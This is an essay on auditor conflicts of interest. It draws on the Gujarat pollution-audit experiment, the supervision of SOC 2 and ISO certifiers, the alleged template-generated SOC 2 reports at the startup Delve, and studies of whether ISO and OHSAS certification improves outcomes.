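The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four changes:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- **Fee:** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
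- **Repeat checks:** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Bonus:** In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of these plants to compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

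| Result | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of particle readings above the limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. A result slightly under the limit probably looked more believable than a perfect one and attracted no attention from the regulator.

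Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system, mostly because they released less water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and when the researchers capped the highest readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, and they were also the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times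 the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Because all four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee without any checks can keep the money without doing better work, and one who faces checks but still needs clients can still profit from a reputation for leniency. Some separate evidence suggests that the bonus had an effect, since reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when it began.

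The researchers tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per plant, including pollution equipment, and the benefits at $7,300. They measured only two years of results, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

Two differences between SOC 2 examinations and pollution audits affect how far the result carries over. First, two accountants may honestly disagree about whether an annual access review is enough, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney can get comparable numbers. Second, Gujarat's plants faced a regulator that could shut them down, whereas the pressure on the payroll firm comes from its customers. If they ignore the exceptions in its report, a more honest auditor won't make the firm any safer.

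### Which auditors record more violations

Brands that buy from factories also commission audits, to check working conditions against a code of conduct. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, summarize their analysis of nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Audits recorded fewer violations in these circumstances:

- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer
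- the audit team had visited that supplier before
- the auditors had less experience or training
- all the auditors were men

These auditors were not randomly assigned, so the differences are weaker evidence than the results of the Gujarat experiment. A supplier that volunteers to pay might have better working conditions, for example, and a returning team might find fewer violations because the supplier fixed those found last time. Still, the payment result is in the same direction as the experiment's. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

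The findings on training and repeat visits suggest remedies that don't require changing how auditors are paid. A customer can ask who will examine the supplier, what technical experience they have, and how many years they have worked with that supplier.

### Who supervises SOC 2 auditors

An accounting firm needs a state license to perform SOC 2 examinations. In Texas, for example, accountants may offer attestation services only through a firm licensed by the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy. Under the Texas Administrative Code's *Disciplinary Powers of the Board*, the board can revoke a license, refuse to renew it or suspend it for up to five years. Fifty-five state and territorial boards are responsible for disciplining accountants, according to NASBA's *Enforcement Guide*.

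Peer review is more routine. The AICPA (2026) standards require a firm that performs SOC 2 examinations to have a system review, in which other accountants assess how the firm manages quality and look at some of its engagements. State societies of accountants administer most reviews. The firm passes, passes with deficiencies or fails, and must agree to corrective actions after either of the last two results. The reviewed firm normally hires its own reviewer, which creates the same conflict of interest as a client paying its auditor, but the administering body checks the reviewer's work before accepting it.

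In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that a single SOC 2 engagement is often too little to judge a firm by. The new guidance, as the Journal of Accountancy describes it, works in steps:

1. The reviewer finds out how the firm uses compliance platforms, whether its timelines are reasonable, and whether it adapts its work to each client. The AICPA's alert to reviewers also names engagement hours as a risk factor.
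2. If something looks wrong, the reviewer selects several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners.
3. The reviewer compares the reports with one another and with those of earlier years, looking for identical work.
4. If the firm did not adapt its work to each client's risks, the reviewer will probably classify the engagements as "nonconforming", meaning that they materially violate professional standards.

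That makes a poor rating more likely. The firm may then have to change its quality system or pay an outsider to review completed engagements, but neither step involves warning customers who have already relied on a copied report.

Comparing five reports will catch a firm that copies everything. It is less effective when a firm copies only some of its reports, because the sample has to include at least two copies. If half of a large firm's reports are copies, five random reports will include two or more about 81% of the time. If a tenth are copies, the figure falls to 8%. If one partner produces all the copies, a sample with each report from a different partner will never include two. Some similarity is legitimate, since two small software companies on the same cloud host may well need the same tests. The reviewer has to ask why the work is identical, and should redo a few tests. A careless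 auditor could use AI to make copied reports look different, but that wouldn't produce evidence that the tests took place.

AICPA staff planned, from June 2026, to identify upcoming reviews of firms with SOC 2 clients and contact the reviewers early. In some cases an expert also checks the reviewer's conclusions about a particular engagement.

No state board appears to have disciplined a firm for lax SOC 2 work in a widely reported case, though each board publishes its own decisions, so a case could easily go unnoticed. Boards do act on poor financial audits. In 2017 the Maryland Board of Public Accountancy suspended a license for 60 days over a failure to follow auditing standards. The Virginia Board of Accountancy's *Board Disciplinary Actions* (2025) lists a firm that issued audit reports while knowingly avoiding peer review, then enrolled and failed the review. The board suspended the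 firm for two years in 2020 and fined it $2,500.

State boards may have seen few SOC 2 complaints because few people have both access to the reports and a reason to complain. The reports are confidential, the client is usually happy with a clean opinion, and a customer who spots a bad report can ask for a better one. Jeff Cook, another member of the SOC 2 working group, says that firms that break the standards should be reported to their state board. A customer who finds that a report is an obvious template should file a complaint with the board.

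### Who supervises ISO certifiers

Accreditation bodies such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States check ISO certifiers against the rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. These bodies belong to Global ACI, which began operating on January 1, 2026, and took over the work of two older associations, one for certification and one for laboratories. Global ACI brings together accreditation bodies and other interested parties from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*. Its members recognize one another's accreditations under a single arrangement, so a customer in Canada can rely on a certificate from a certifier accredited in Spain.

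Certifiers pay fees to their accreditation body, so here too the supervised party pays the supervisor. EU law reduces shopping around by allowing only one national accreditation body per country, while certifiers in the United States can choose between competing bodies.

Accreditation bodies must publish suspensions and withdrawals. UKAS's *Sanctions* gives these numbers for certification bodies of all kinds, including those that certify products:

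| Year | Suspensions imposed | Withdrawals imposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025 | 0 | 3 |
| 2026, to September | 5 | 0 |

The rise in suspensions in 2026 may reflect stricter supervision, worse auditing or chance, and the counts don't include reasons. ANAB does publish reasons. Of the 78 withdrawals it has listed since 2020, 72 were voluntary, often because another company had bought the certifier. Only one entry mentions nonconformity, and it also mentions financial reasons. ANAB lists eight suspensions since 2022 and attributes none of them to poor auditing, though a certifier in trouble might withdraw voluntarily before ANAB acts.

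Such low numbers could mean that certifiers do good work or that their supervisors rarely catch bad work. The results of repeat audits would help tell these apart, but suspension lists don't include them.

Accreditation bodies can be tough on prominent certifiers. In July 2023, Ireland's accreditation body suspended some of the national standards body's certification functions after an audit in June found several nonconformities, according to a parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2023). The standards body could keep auditing clients under ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, though, if it met certain conditions.

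When a certifier's accreditation is suspended, its existing certificates stay valid unless they are found to have been issued incorrectly, as UKAS explains. The certifier has to inform its clients, but not everyone who relied on their certificates. In the Netherlands, a suspended certifier has six months to improve, according to RvA's *Suspensions and withdrawals*. A customer should therefore check the certifier's current status as well as the certificate's.

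### The profession's defense

Accountants have a reasonable case for letting clients choose their auditors. A client can pick an auditor who understands its technology and keep that auditor long enough for them to learn the business. Auditors also have a reputation to protect, because a client's careful customers will reject a boilerplate report and the client will have wasted its money. The AICPA calls peer review one of its most powerful tools and says that expert checks on reviewers have improved the work of both firms and reviewers since the mid-2010s. It is also considering a SOC Quality Center, whose members could display a badge of quality.

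Duflo and colleagues found some support for the argument about reputation, since even in Gujarat auditors known for accuracy could apparently charge more. But plants that hired their own auditors still got false readings 29% of the time, so reputation was far too weak to keep auditors honest. It may work better in SOC 2, where the readers are paying customers, but only if they read more of the report than the auditor's opinion. A badge for accounting firms would help only if joining required repeat checks of their work.

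### Remedies and their costs

**Repeat checks** offer the most for the money. A second auditor could draw a fresh sample from the payroll firm's release log and compare the results with the first auditor's. If a scheme rechecked one examination in 20, and each recheck cost half as much as the original, total audit costs would rise by 2.5%. Rechecking one in five, the rate in Gujarat, would add 10%. The second auditor could do the work months later, because the logs would still be available. But repeat checks work better on facts, such as whether a change had an approval, than on judgments about whether a control is strong enough. They also require someone with the power to punish auditors who fail them.

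Random assignment prevents clients from rewarding lenient auditors, but it also prevents them from avoiding incompetent ones. A new auditor must spend time learning the client's systems, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields. A three-year assignment would fit the ISO cycle. Assignment also needs legal force, because SOC 2 is voluntary and a client unhappy with its assigned auditor could buy a different kind of report. A milder version would let the client choose from three qualified auditors drawn at random.

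**Pooled fees** require someone to set the price. If the fee is too low, auditors will cut corners, and if it is too high, clients will pay for work they don't need. The audit-time table for ISO 9001 could be a starting point, though it relies on headcount. Customers could instead pay for the audit, which fits the findings of Hugill and colleagues. But each of the payroll firm's customers would prefer that another customer pay.

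**Rotation** looks weaker on its own. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years per plant, but the plant still chose the next firm. Rotating individual auditors within a firm is cheaper than changing firms and may bring a fresh view of the client's systems, but the new auditors need time to learn them.

**Liability** would let customers recover losses from a negligent auditor. It would also raise auditors' insurance costs and probably their fees, and could lead them to avoid the risky clients who most need an audit. Lawsuits can be slow and unpredictable, as they were over PIP's breast implants, where the cases took years and ended differently in France and Germany. Liability works best as a last resort for serious negligence.

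**A public oversight board** could inspect auditors and punish them without waiting for a customer to sue. The PCAOB does this for US public companies' auditors, and some people have proposed a similar body for AI auditors. In February 2025 the PCAOB barred an accountant from working for the firms it oversees and imposed a $10,000 penalty (*Order Instituting Disciplinary Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing Sanctions*, 2025). A board needs expert staff and steady funding, and small audit firms may struggle to afford inspections. It can also be slow. Accounting Today's *PwC and UK partner hit with £3M fine over Babcock audit* (2026) reports that British sanctions for audits of the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years came in July 2026. Customers would have replaced SOC 2 reports from those years several times by then.

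For a legislator, the strongest combination would be repeat checks, a board that can act on the results, and assigned auditors where a failure could harm people who never chose the client. A large customer can get part of the benefit without a new law by writing into its contract with the payroll firm a right to choose and pay a second auditor to repeat a few tests each year. The firm's own auditor should know about that clause before starting work.

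## Recognizing a failed audit in the Delve reports

A customer who repeats a few tests will soon find out if the first auditor never did them. On March 18, 2026, the anonymous author DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that accounting firms had signed hundreds of SOC 2 reports without testing anything. DeepDelver accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of writing the auditors' test results and opinions itself. Delve denies this. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, pointed out that the allegations were still unproven in May, and no court, state board or professional body appears to have ruled on them since.

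Delve's clients still need an outside accounting firm to test their evidence and sign the report. DeepDelver claims to work for a former client and to have compared experiences with users at several other clients.

By that account, the client had reason for doubt before the audit began. Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then lowered the price to $6,000 with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. If the whole fee had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, and nothing would have been left for either audit. DeepDelver says the client never got the penetration test, because Delve told it that an automated scan was enough.

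### Where the evidence comes from

In December 2025, several hundred Delve clients were told by email that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to their audit reports. DeepDelver reproduces a message in which Delve's chief executive blamed human error and confirmed that the spreadsheet contained "links to draft audit reports". The chief executive later wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretenses, copied its audit-tracking spreadsheet and used it in a smear campaign.

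Both statements imply that the spreadsheet is real. If someone stole it, the theft could matter in court and is a reason to distrust the parts of the story that depend on DeepDelver's word. But it has little bearing on whether hundreds of drafts contain the same sentences, which others can check in the files DeepDelver posted.

The leaked files are not a random sample of Delve's work. Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers, so the 494 reports cover at most about 29% of them. Nearly all the reports were meant for one audit firm. DeepDelver obtained a report for a Delve client from a different audit firm and found that its tests and conclusions were specific to that client. The findings below apply to the leaked drafts and may not hold for every company that used the software.

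### Comparing the text

DeepDelver had 575 files in text form. Of these, 81 were ISO 27001 forms and 494 were SOC 2 reports, including 259 type 2 reports. DeepDelver searched all the files for particular sentences, because comparing pages by eye doesn't work well when a longer company name or a larger logo pushes the text onto the next page.

A clumsy sentence about security software "with the feature of scanning the device automatically" appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports, and one with a grammatical mistake ("an organization-wide Information Security Policies") appeared in 492. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct sentences, because two people following the same standard may well choose the same correct words but are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

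The search counts sentences, so it doesn't prove that the reports were the same throughout. Chio's summary that 493 reports were nearly identical is therefore stronger than the search supports. DeepDelver does claim that clients supplied only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organization chart. A fuller comparison would remove the clients' names and measure how much of the remaining text matched.

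In the one report without the clumsy sentence, the client had replaced the standard description with a detailed one of its own. The tests and conclusions were still the same as every other client's and, according to DeepDelver, had no connection to the system described. An auditor who had read the new description would probably have changed at least some tests.

Other traces suggest that a program filled in a template. Some rows of the spreadsheet had random letters such as "sdf" in place of a company name, and the same letters appeared in the matching drafts. Other cells held error messages from a script. The section on cloud hosting was identical for every host except for the host's name. One sentence was missing its opening "The" until early August 2025, and all later drafts included it. All this is hard to explain without a shared template. Delve acknowledges using templates, so the dispute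 is about what the template contained and what the auditors did with it.

### The same results for 259 clients

The type 2 drafts are more damaging because they contain test results as well as descriptions. In all 259, the results for four controls stated that the auditor could not test them because nothing had happened to trigger them. Supposedly, no client had a security incident, made a significant change in key staff or lost a customer during the period, which DeepDelver puts at three months. The fourth control required cybersecurity insurance, but its result mentioned only that there had been no cyber incidents, which has nothing to do with whether the client had a policy.

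If each client had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or about one in 700 billion. If the chance for each client were 99%, perhaps because many were young companies with few customers to lose, the result would be about 7%, which is conceivable. But according to the drafts, no client had an incident or a staff change either. If each of the three events had a 1% chance of happening at any one client, and they were independent, the chance that none happened at any of the 259 would be about 0.04%. Somebody almost certainly wrote these results without asking each client what had happened.

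Some drafts also had the steps in an impossible order. They already contained the auditor's test results and final opinion, while the spaces for the client's description, diagram and signature were still empty. An auditor can reasonably plan tests or start from a form with standard headings before learning what the system is, but can't know at that point whether a control worked.

So we can strongly infer that the drafts came from a shared template and that at least some of the conclusions came before the evidence. It is less certain that the auditors signed them without doing any work. An auditor could receive a draft with "no exceptions noted" already filled in, test everything and correct whatever was wrong, but then the final report should differ from the draft. DeepDelver compared some final reports with their drafts and found no differences in the text. In the main example, the auditor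 had added only a digital signature.

An unchanged draft might mean that the client had no problems. That explanation would be very hard to believe for hundreds of unchanged drafts, but DeepDelver doesn't say how many final reports it checked. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence, because a real audit leaves records of which items the auditor sampled, who examined them and when. If the audit firms can produce such records for these clients, the most serious allegation fails.

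### Delve's defense

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, which Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* dates to March 20, argues that Delve gives customers a draft to edit, after which licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final report. It also argues that overlap between reports "is expected" because most compliance platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on published standards. Delve adds that auditors supplied the report templates, and that its policies and board minutes are "starting points only".

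Overlap can reasonably explain similar controls and much of the standard language in a system description, but not why the results were the same or why a result about incidents appeared beside a control about insurance. If auditors did supply the templates with the results already in them, they would be more to blame, but a customer would have no more reason to trust the reports.

DeepDelver also quotes an earlier article in which Delve claimed that "no two audit reports are the same". Delve's later position, that similarity is normal, is easier to defend.

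Delve's chief executive then apologized to customers, wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and announced that it was removing some audit firms and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". The statement still called the posts a mix of fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots. The changes are consistent with the allegations, but a company that is losing customers might make them even if the allegations were false. Cherry-picking is a fair complaint about screenshots, but a much weaker one about a search of every leaked report.

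### Who knew, and whether the clients were insecure

The test entries suggest that someone at Delve built or tried out the report generator. It would take internal messages or testimony to establish who knew how the auditors used its output, and whether anyone meant to deceive customers.

DeepDelver writes that their company, a Delve client, knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and minutes of a board meeting that never took place. The admission is embarrassing, which makes the account more believable, but it also makes it harder to see clients only as victims. Management signs an assertion in every SOC 2 report, so a client that accepts invented minutes can't put all the blame on its software. Other clients may have treated the same templates as guidance and held real meetings.

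A worthless audit also doesn't mean the client's security is poor. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) says the company's controls "exist and operate independently of Delve", and that could well be true. But a customer who receives the report still has no independent evidence either way.

DeepDelver's own company seems to have had a lot of work left after going through Delve's process. That process took about 4 hours plus 2 hours per employee, which would be 44 hours for a company of 20 people. Doing the work properly afterwards took more than 200 hours. This is only one dissatisfied client, though, and nobody has published a similar comparison for Delve's other clients.

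### What a buyer could have seen

Most buyers had a single report, and reading it in the usual way would have revealed several of the problems. Finding the others required a second report, or information that only the client or Delve had.

| Sign that DeepDelver describes | What a reader needs to spot it |
|---|---|
| Management's assertion names all five categories, but the auditor's tests cover only security | One report |
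| The control concerns insurance, but the test result concerns incidents | One report |
| The description promises a private network for remote access that no control covers | One report |
| The license number belongs to a different audit firm from the one on the cover (found in one draft) | One report and a license lookup |
| The auditor sampled new contractors at a company that had none | One report and knowledge of the company |
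| The same odd sentences and mistakes recur | Two reports |
| No client lost a customer or changed key staff | Many reports |
| A small correction appears in every report after a certain date | Many dated reports |
| The auditor's conclusions precede the client's description | An unfinished draft |

The category mismatch is probably the easiest to catch. A buyer who needs assurance about availability would look under that heading for tests of backups and recovery and find none. This alone could be a clerical error. The insurance result is harder to excuse, because anyone who had looked at the client's policy would have noticed that the result didn't answer the question.

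Customers can also check a report against public information. Suppose the payroll firm's support contractor sends it a report covering April through June, and the auditor notes in it that no key staff changed. If the contractor announced a new head of technology in May, the payroll firm has found a mistake that a real inquiry should have prevented. It could then ask the auditor what they inspected for that control. IANS recommends getting written confirmation that the auditors designed and carried out their own tests, and asking the platform vendor what the auditor can access and at what stage.

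A large buyer may already hold two reports from the same audit firm, so it can also compare their test sections, which takes a few minutes with ordinary software. Identical controls and procedures may have a legitimate reason, but identical mistakes and identical facts about two different companies need an explanation. The AICPA's guidance for peer reviewers relies on the same kind of comparison. Most small buyers can't compare reports this way because SOC 2 reports are confidential and customers can't freely share them.

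### What followed

Customers reacted quickly. For *Doomsday for Delve*, Gazetteer SF contacted all 11 clients that DeepDelver had named. Only a handful replied, and none of them stood by Delve. Many of the 11 had publicly announced that they were leaving.

Delve offered its customers a free second audit, a free penetration test and engagement letters from auditors. The second audit is the most useful of these, but Delve would pay for it and recommend the auditor, so a cautious customer should choose its own auditor. An engagement letter records what an auditor has agreed to do and doesn't show that the work was done. Delve also promised "AICPA-accredited" auditors, but the AICPA doesn't accredit audit firms.

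*The Delve Scandal* (2026), a post on the blog of the vendor Captain Compliance, reports that the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed Delve from its company directory around April 3 and asked Delve's founders to leave. The post relies partly on a leaked internal message about a breakdown of trust. It also describes a separate accusation, which Delve denies, that Delve sold another startup's open-source software as its own. Y Combinator's decision is therefore weak evidence about the audits.

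The legal consequences are less clear. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* blames Delve's audits for a data breach at Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers. A plaintiff filed a class action against Mercor in a federal court in California on April 1, alleging that the company lacked basic security. But the lawsuit doesn't prove anything about Delve, and even if an audit report was false, a proper audit might not have prevented the breach.

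Former clients may have to correct what they told others. Chio writes that at least one public company reportedly advertised its type 2 audit in securities filings based on a Delve report. IANS warns that some clients could face penalties under US health privacy law or EU data protection law. SOC 2 is voluntary, so a bad report wouldn't by itself break those laws. The risk is greatest for clients that lacked the safeguards the laws require, and a bad report may have kept them from finding out that they lacked them.

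Delve said it was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards. As of December 2026, no firm appears to have been publicly disciplined over these reports. If the allegations are true, the firms that signed the reports seem to have kept their licenses and lost only some referrals so far.

### Client-written controls and fraud

Stricter criteria wouldn't have stopped what DeepDelver alleges. An auditor who signs results that someone else wrote could do the same under PCI DSS and certify, without checking, that the client reviewed its user accounts every six months. The remedies for that are repeat checks and penalties, whoever writes the controls.

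The case also exposes a weakness in client-written controls, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on the leak or on any auditor's honesty. DeepDelver examined 322 public web pages on which Delve's SOC 2 clients listed their security measures, and 321 of them listed the same 51 controls. A software vendor seems to have chosen the controls for nearly all of these clients, although the usual argument for letting clients choose is that each company knows its own risks best. A standard list may well be better than what a small startup would write for itself. But if most small clients will adopt a standard list anyway, the case for the AICPA publishing defaults is stronger.

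The freedom to choose also made the copying easier to recognize. Each client is supposed to describe its own system, so hundreds of copies of one clumsy sentence look suspicious to anyone who can see the reports together, whereas hundreds of companies with the same controls would look normal under a fixed rulebook. A state board or the AICPA could require auditors to deposit every SOC 2 report in confidence, then compare the reports with software. A dishonest firm could reword its reports to defeat a text search, but the board or the AICPA could still count how many of the firm's clients had reportedly lost no customers in three months.

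## Measuring whether certified organizations do better

The Delve allegations concern audits that may never have taken place. But even honest audits have little value unless the organizations that pass them are safer, cleaner or more reliable than others. Researchers have mostly tested this on injuries and pollution, because governments collect figures on both, and they know much less about data breaches.

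### Who seeks a certificate

Suppose well-run companies have two security incidents a year, badly run ones have six, and certification has no effect on either number. If 80% of certified companies are well run, compared with 40% of the others, certified companies will average 2.8 incidents a year and the others 4.4. A certifier could truthfully advertise that its clients have 36% fewer incidents, even though certification didn't prevent any.

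This selection effect can also make certificates look worse than they are. Companies in dangerous industries face more pressure to prove that they are careful. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analyzed a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms and found that industries with more accidents, both minor and serious, had a larger share of firms certified to a workplace safety standard. The correlation across 51 industries was about 0.6 for both kinds of accident. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) points out that heavy polluters may likewise seek an environmental certificate to ease pressure on them.

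A customer choosing a payroll supplier may only need to know that certified suppliers are safer, whether certification made them safer or safer suppliers were more likely to get certified. A legislator who wants to make certification compulsory needs to know whether it makes companies safer, because a certificate that every company must hold no longer identifies the better ones.

The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random, but organizations choose whether to seek ISO certification, so researchers have to imitate an experiment. They often match each certified workplace with uncertified ones of similar size, industry and history. They may then compare how the two groups change over time, a method called difference-in-differences. If injuries fall from 10 a year to 7 at a certified site and from 10 to 9 at similar uncertified sites, researchers would estimate that certification prevented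 2 injuries a year. That estimate can be wrong if something else that affects injuries changed at the certified site. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might both apply for a certificate and replace the old machines, and researchers would then attribute the effect of the new machines to certification.

### Workplace injuries

The best evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that the British Standards Institution published in 1999. ISO 45001 has since replaced it. Like the other management-system standards, OHSAS 18001 required procedures but set no limit on injuries.

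Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data for individual workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Using matching and difference-in-differences, the researchers estimate that certification then reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

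*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) found the same selection in Denmark but no further effect. It compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018. The certified group's rate of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The study also found no fall in reportable accidents overall relative to the uncertified group.

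Several things could reconcile the two results. A company may start improving long before the auditor arrives, and Dyreborg and colleagues accept that their Danish study would treat any gains made more than two years ahead as an existing difference. Their estimates are also imprecise. If the figures from before and after certification were statistically independent, the true change could be a fall or a rise of nearly 20%, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

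A certificate may also add less in Denmark because the law requires companies to assess their workplace risks whether or not they are certified. Certified workplaces were also exempt from visits by the labor inspectorate, according to *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022). The comparison may therefore be partly between private audits and government inspections, and a private audit that worked as well as the inspection it replaced would show no effect.

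ISO 9001, the quality standard, contains little about workers, but it could affect them by making work more orderly. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) followed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted the standard were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived increased sales, jobs and average pay faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not fall.

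Selection probably explains a good deal of the survival result, since a company that expects to close next year has little reason to pay for a three-year certificate. Matching on size and industry can't fully remove this bias, because managers know things about their company's prospects that don't appear in the data.

### Pollution and the law

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a much-cited study of the environmental standard ISO 14001, measured whether certified facilities complied better with clean air rules. It covered 3,709 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. On average, a facility was out of compliance for 11.4% of 2000 and 2001, or about 2.7 months. Potoski and Prakash estimate that certification reduced this time by 7.7 percentage points, or about 1.8 months. The 95% confidence interval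 for the reduction runs from roughly one week to more than three months, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

They dealt with selection by first modeling which facilities would join, using their earlier violations, inspections, size and emissions. They then estimated the effect of joining after adjusting for that model. They assumed that a facility's earlier emissions affected its later compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. This is debatable, because a large polluter may have more complicated equipment and therefore more ways to break the rules. The result held when they relaxed the assumption and when they measured compliance in other ways.

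Potoski and Prakash also studied emissions in *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), which analyzed more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their pollution more than the others did. The benefit may depend on how much a facility pollutes, since one that releases little has less to cut. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* (2016), an earlier draft of the study by Nemati and colleagues, found a statistically significant reduction among the top 10% of toxic releases by US makers of transportation equipment.

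The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had a worse record. The industry's US trade association required its members to join and follow codes of good practice, but for years did not require outside audits. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied that period in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and found no sign that joining made members cut emissions faster than other chemical companies. They concluded that such programs are hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the program's reputation while other members do the work.

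Outside audits may well explain part of the difference between Responsible Care and ISO 14001, but the two programs also recruited differently. Factory managers chose to adopt ISO 14001, while chemical companies had to accept Responsible Care to stay in their trade association. The Responsible Care group therefore included more companies that had no interest in the program. A law that made certification compulsory would also bring in companies with no interest in it.

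### What the reviews conclude

According to Madsen and colleagues, a 2007 review of safety management systems by Robson and colleagues found only 13 original studies and judged just one to be of high quality. The review concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend for or against such systems. The US and Danish studies are far larger than most of the earlier ones, but their results conflict.

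There is more research on ISO 14001, but it is also uneven. Many studies use similar methods, cover a few countries and rely on companies' own descriptions of their performance. Managers who have paid for a certificate aren't neutral judges of whether it worked. Journals may also prefer studies that find an effect, so counting favorable studies probably overstates the benefit.

Certified workplaces seem safer than comparable uncertified ones, but part of that difference existed before certification. Certification itself probably reduces ordinary injuries by at most about a fifth, and may not reduce them at all. It may also reduce pollution on average where outsiders audit the system, though not necessarily at every certified factory.

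*Making occupational health and safety management systems ‘work’* (2020), a review of OHSAS 18001, examined when certification works rather than estimating one average effect. It found that success depends on particular combinations of conditions inside the company and how it uses the system. For example, a safety committee with a budget and the authority to stop dangerous work is likely to achieve more than one that only approves meeting minutes. This may explain why large studies disagree, since they average over companies that use the standard very differently.

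### Certificates without the daily work

Researchers call it symbolic adoption when a company gets the certificate but largely ignores the standard between audits. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann tested the consequences for ISO 14001 by separating certified facilities according to how thoroughly they had put the standard into practice. Ferron Vilchez (2016) summarizes the result: facilities that implemented the standard poorly did not differ significantly in environmental performance from those without it. These firms had not put much time or money into maintaining and updating their management systems.

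An outsider can't see this difference on the certificate. If half of certified factories cut their pollution by 20% and the other half change nothing, a study will report an average cut of 10%, which describes neither group.

Madsen and colleagues offer the clearest count of how common symbolic adoption is. They surveyed managers and employee representatives at 630 certified and 1,917 uncertified Danish workplaces. The questions covered management processes, such as risk assessments and assigned responsibilities, and practical prevention, such as safety instruction and reducing physical strain. In this table, a "weak" score is one that falls in the range of the lowest 40% of uncertified workplaces:

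| Management processes | Practical prevention | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 69.2% | 44.8% |
| Strong | Weak | 14.8% | 15.3% |
| Weak | Strong | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Weak | Weak | 6.5% | 24.7% |

Most certified workplaces therefore do more than keep good paperwork, which is evidence against the harshest criticism of these standards. But about one in seven had good processes and weak prevention, almost the same share as among uncertified workplaces, so certification didn't seem to create paper programs or screen them out. Another 6.5% of certified workplaces were weak on both processes and prevention despite regular audits.

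The workplaces reported on themselves, and certified workplaces have more practice at giving auditors the right answers. Both employees and managers answered, which helps, but the survey measured effort and not accidents. Because it was done at one point in time, it can't show whether certification caused the extra effort.

The two groups differed most in how far they had built safety into ordinary management. On a scale from 0 to 100, certified workplaces averaged 87 and the others 60. Madsen and colleagues also emphasize commitment from management, learning from problems, adapting the system to the organization and following up risk assessments with practical changes.

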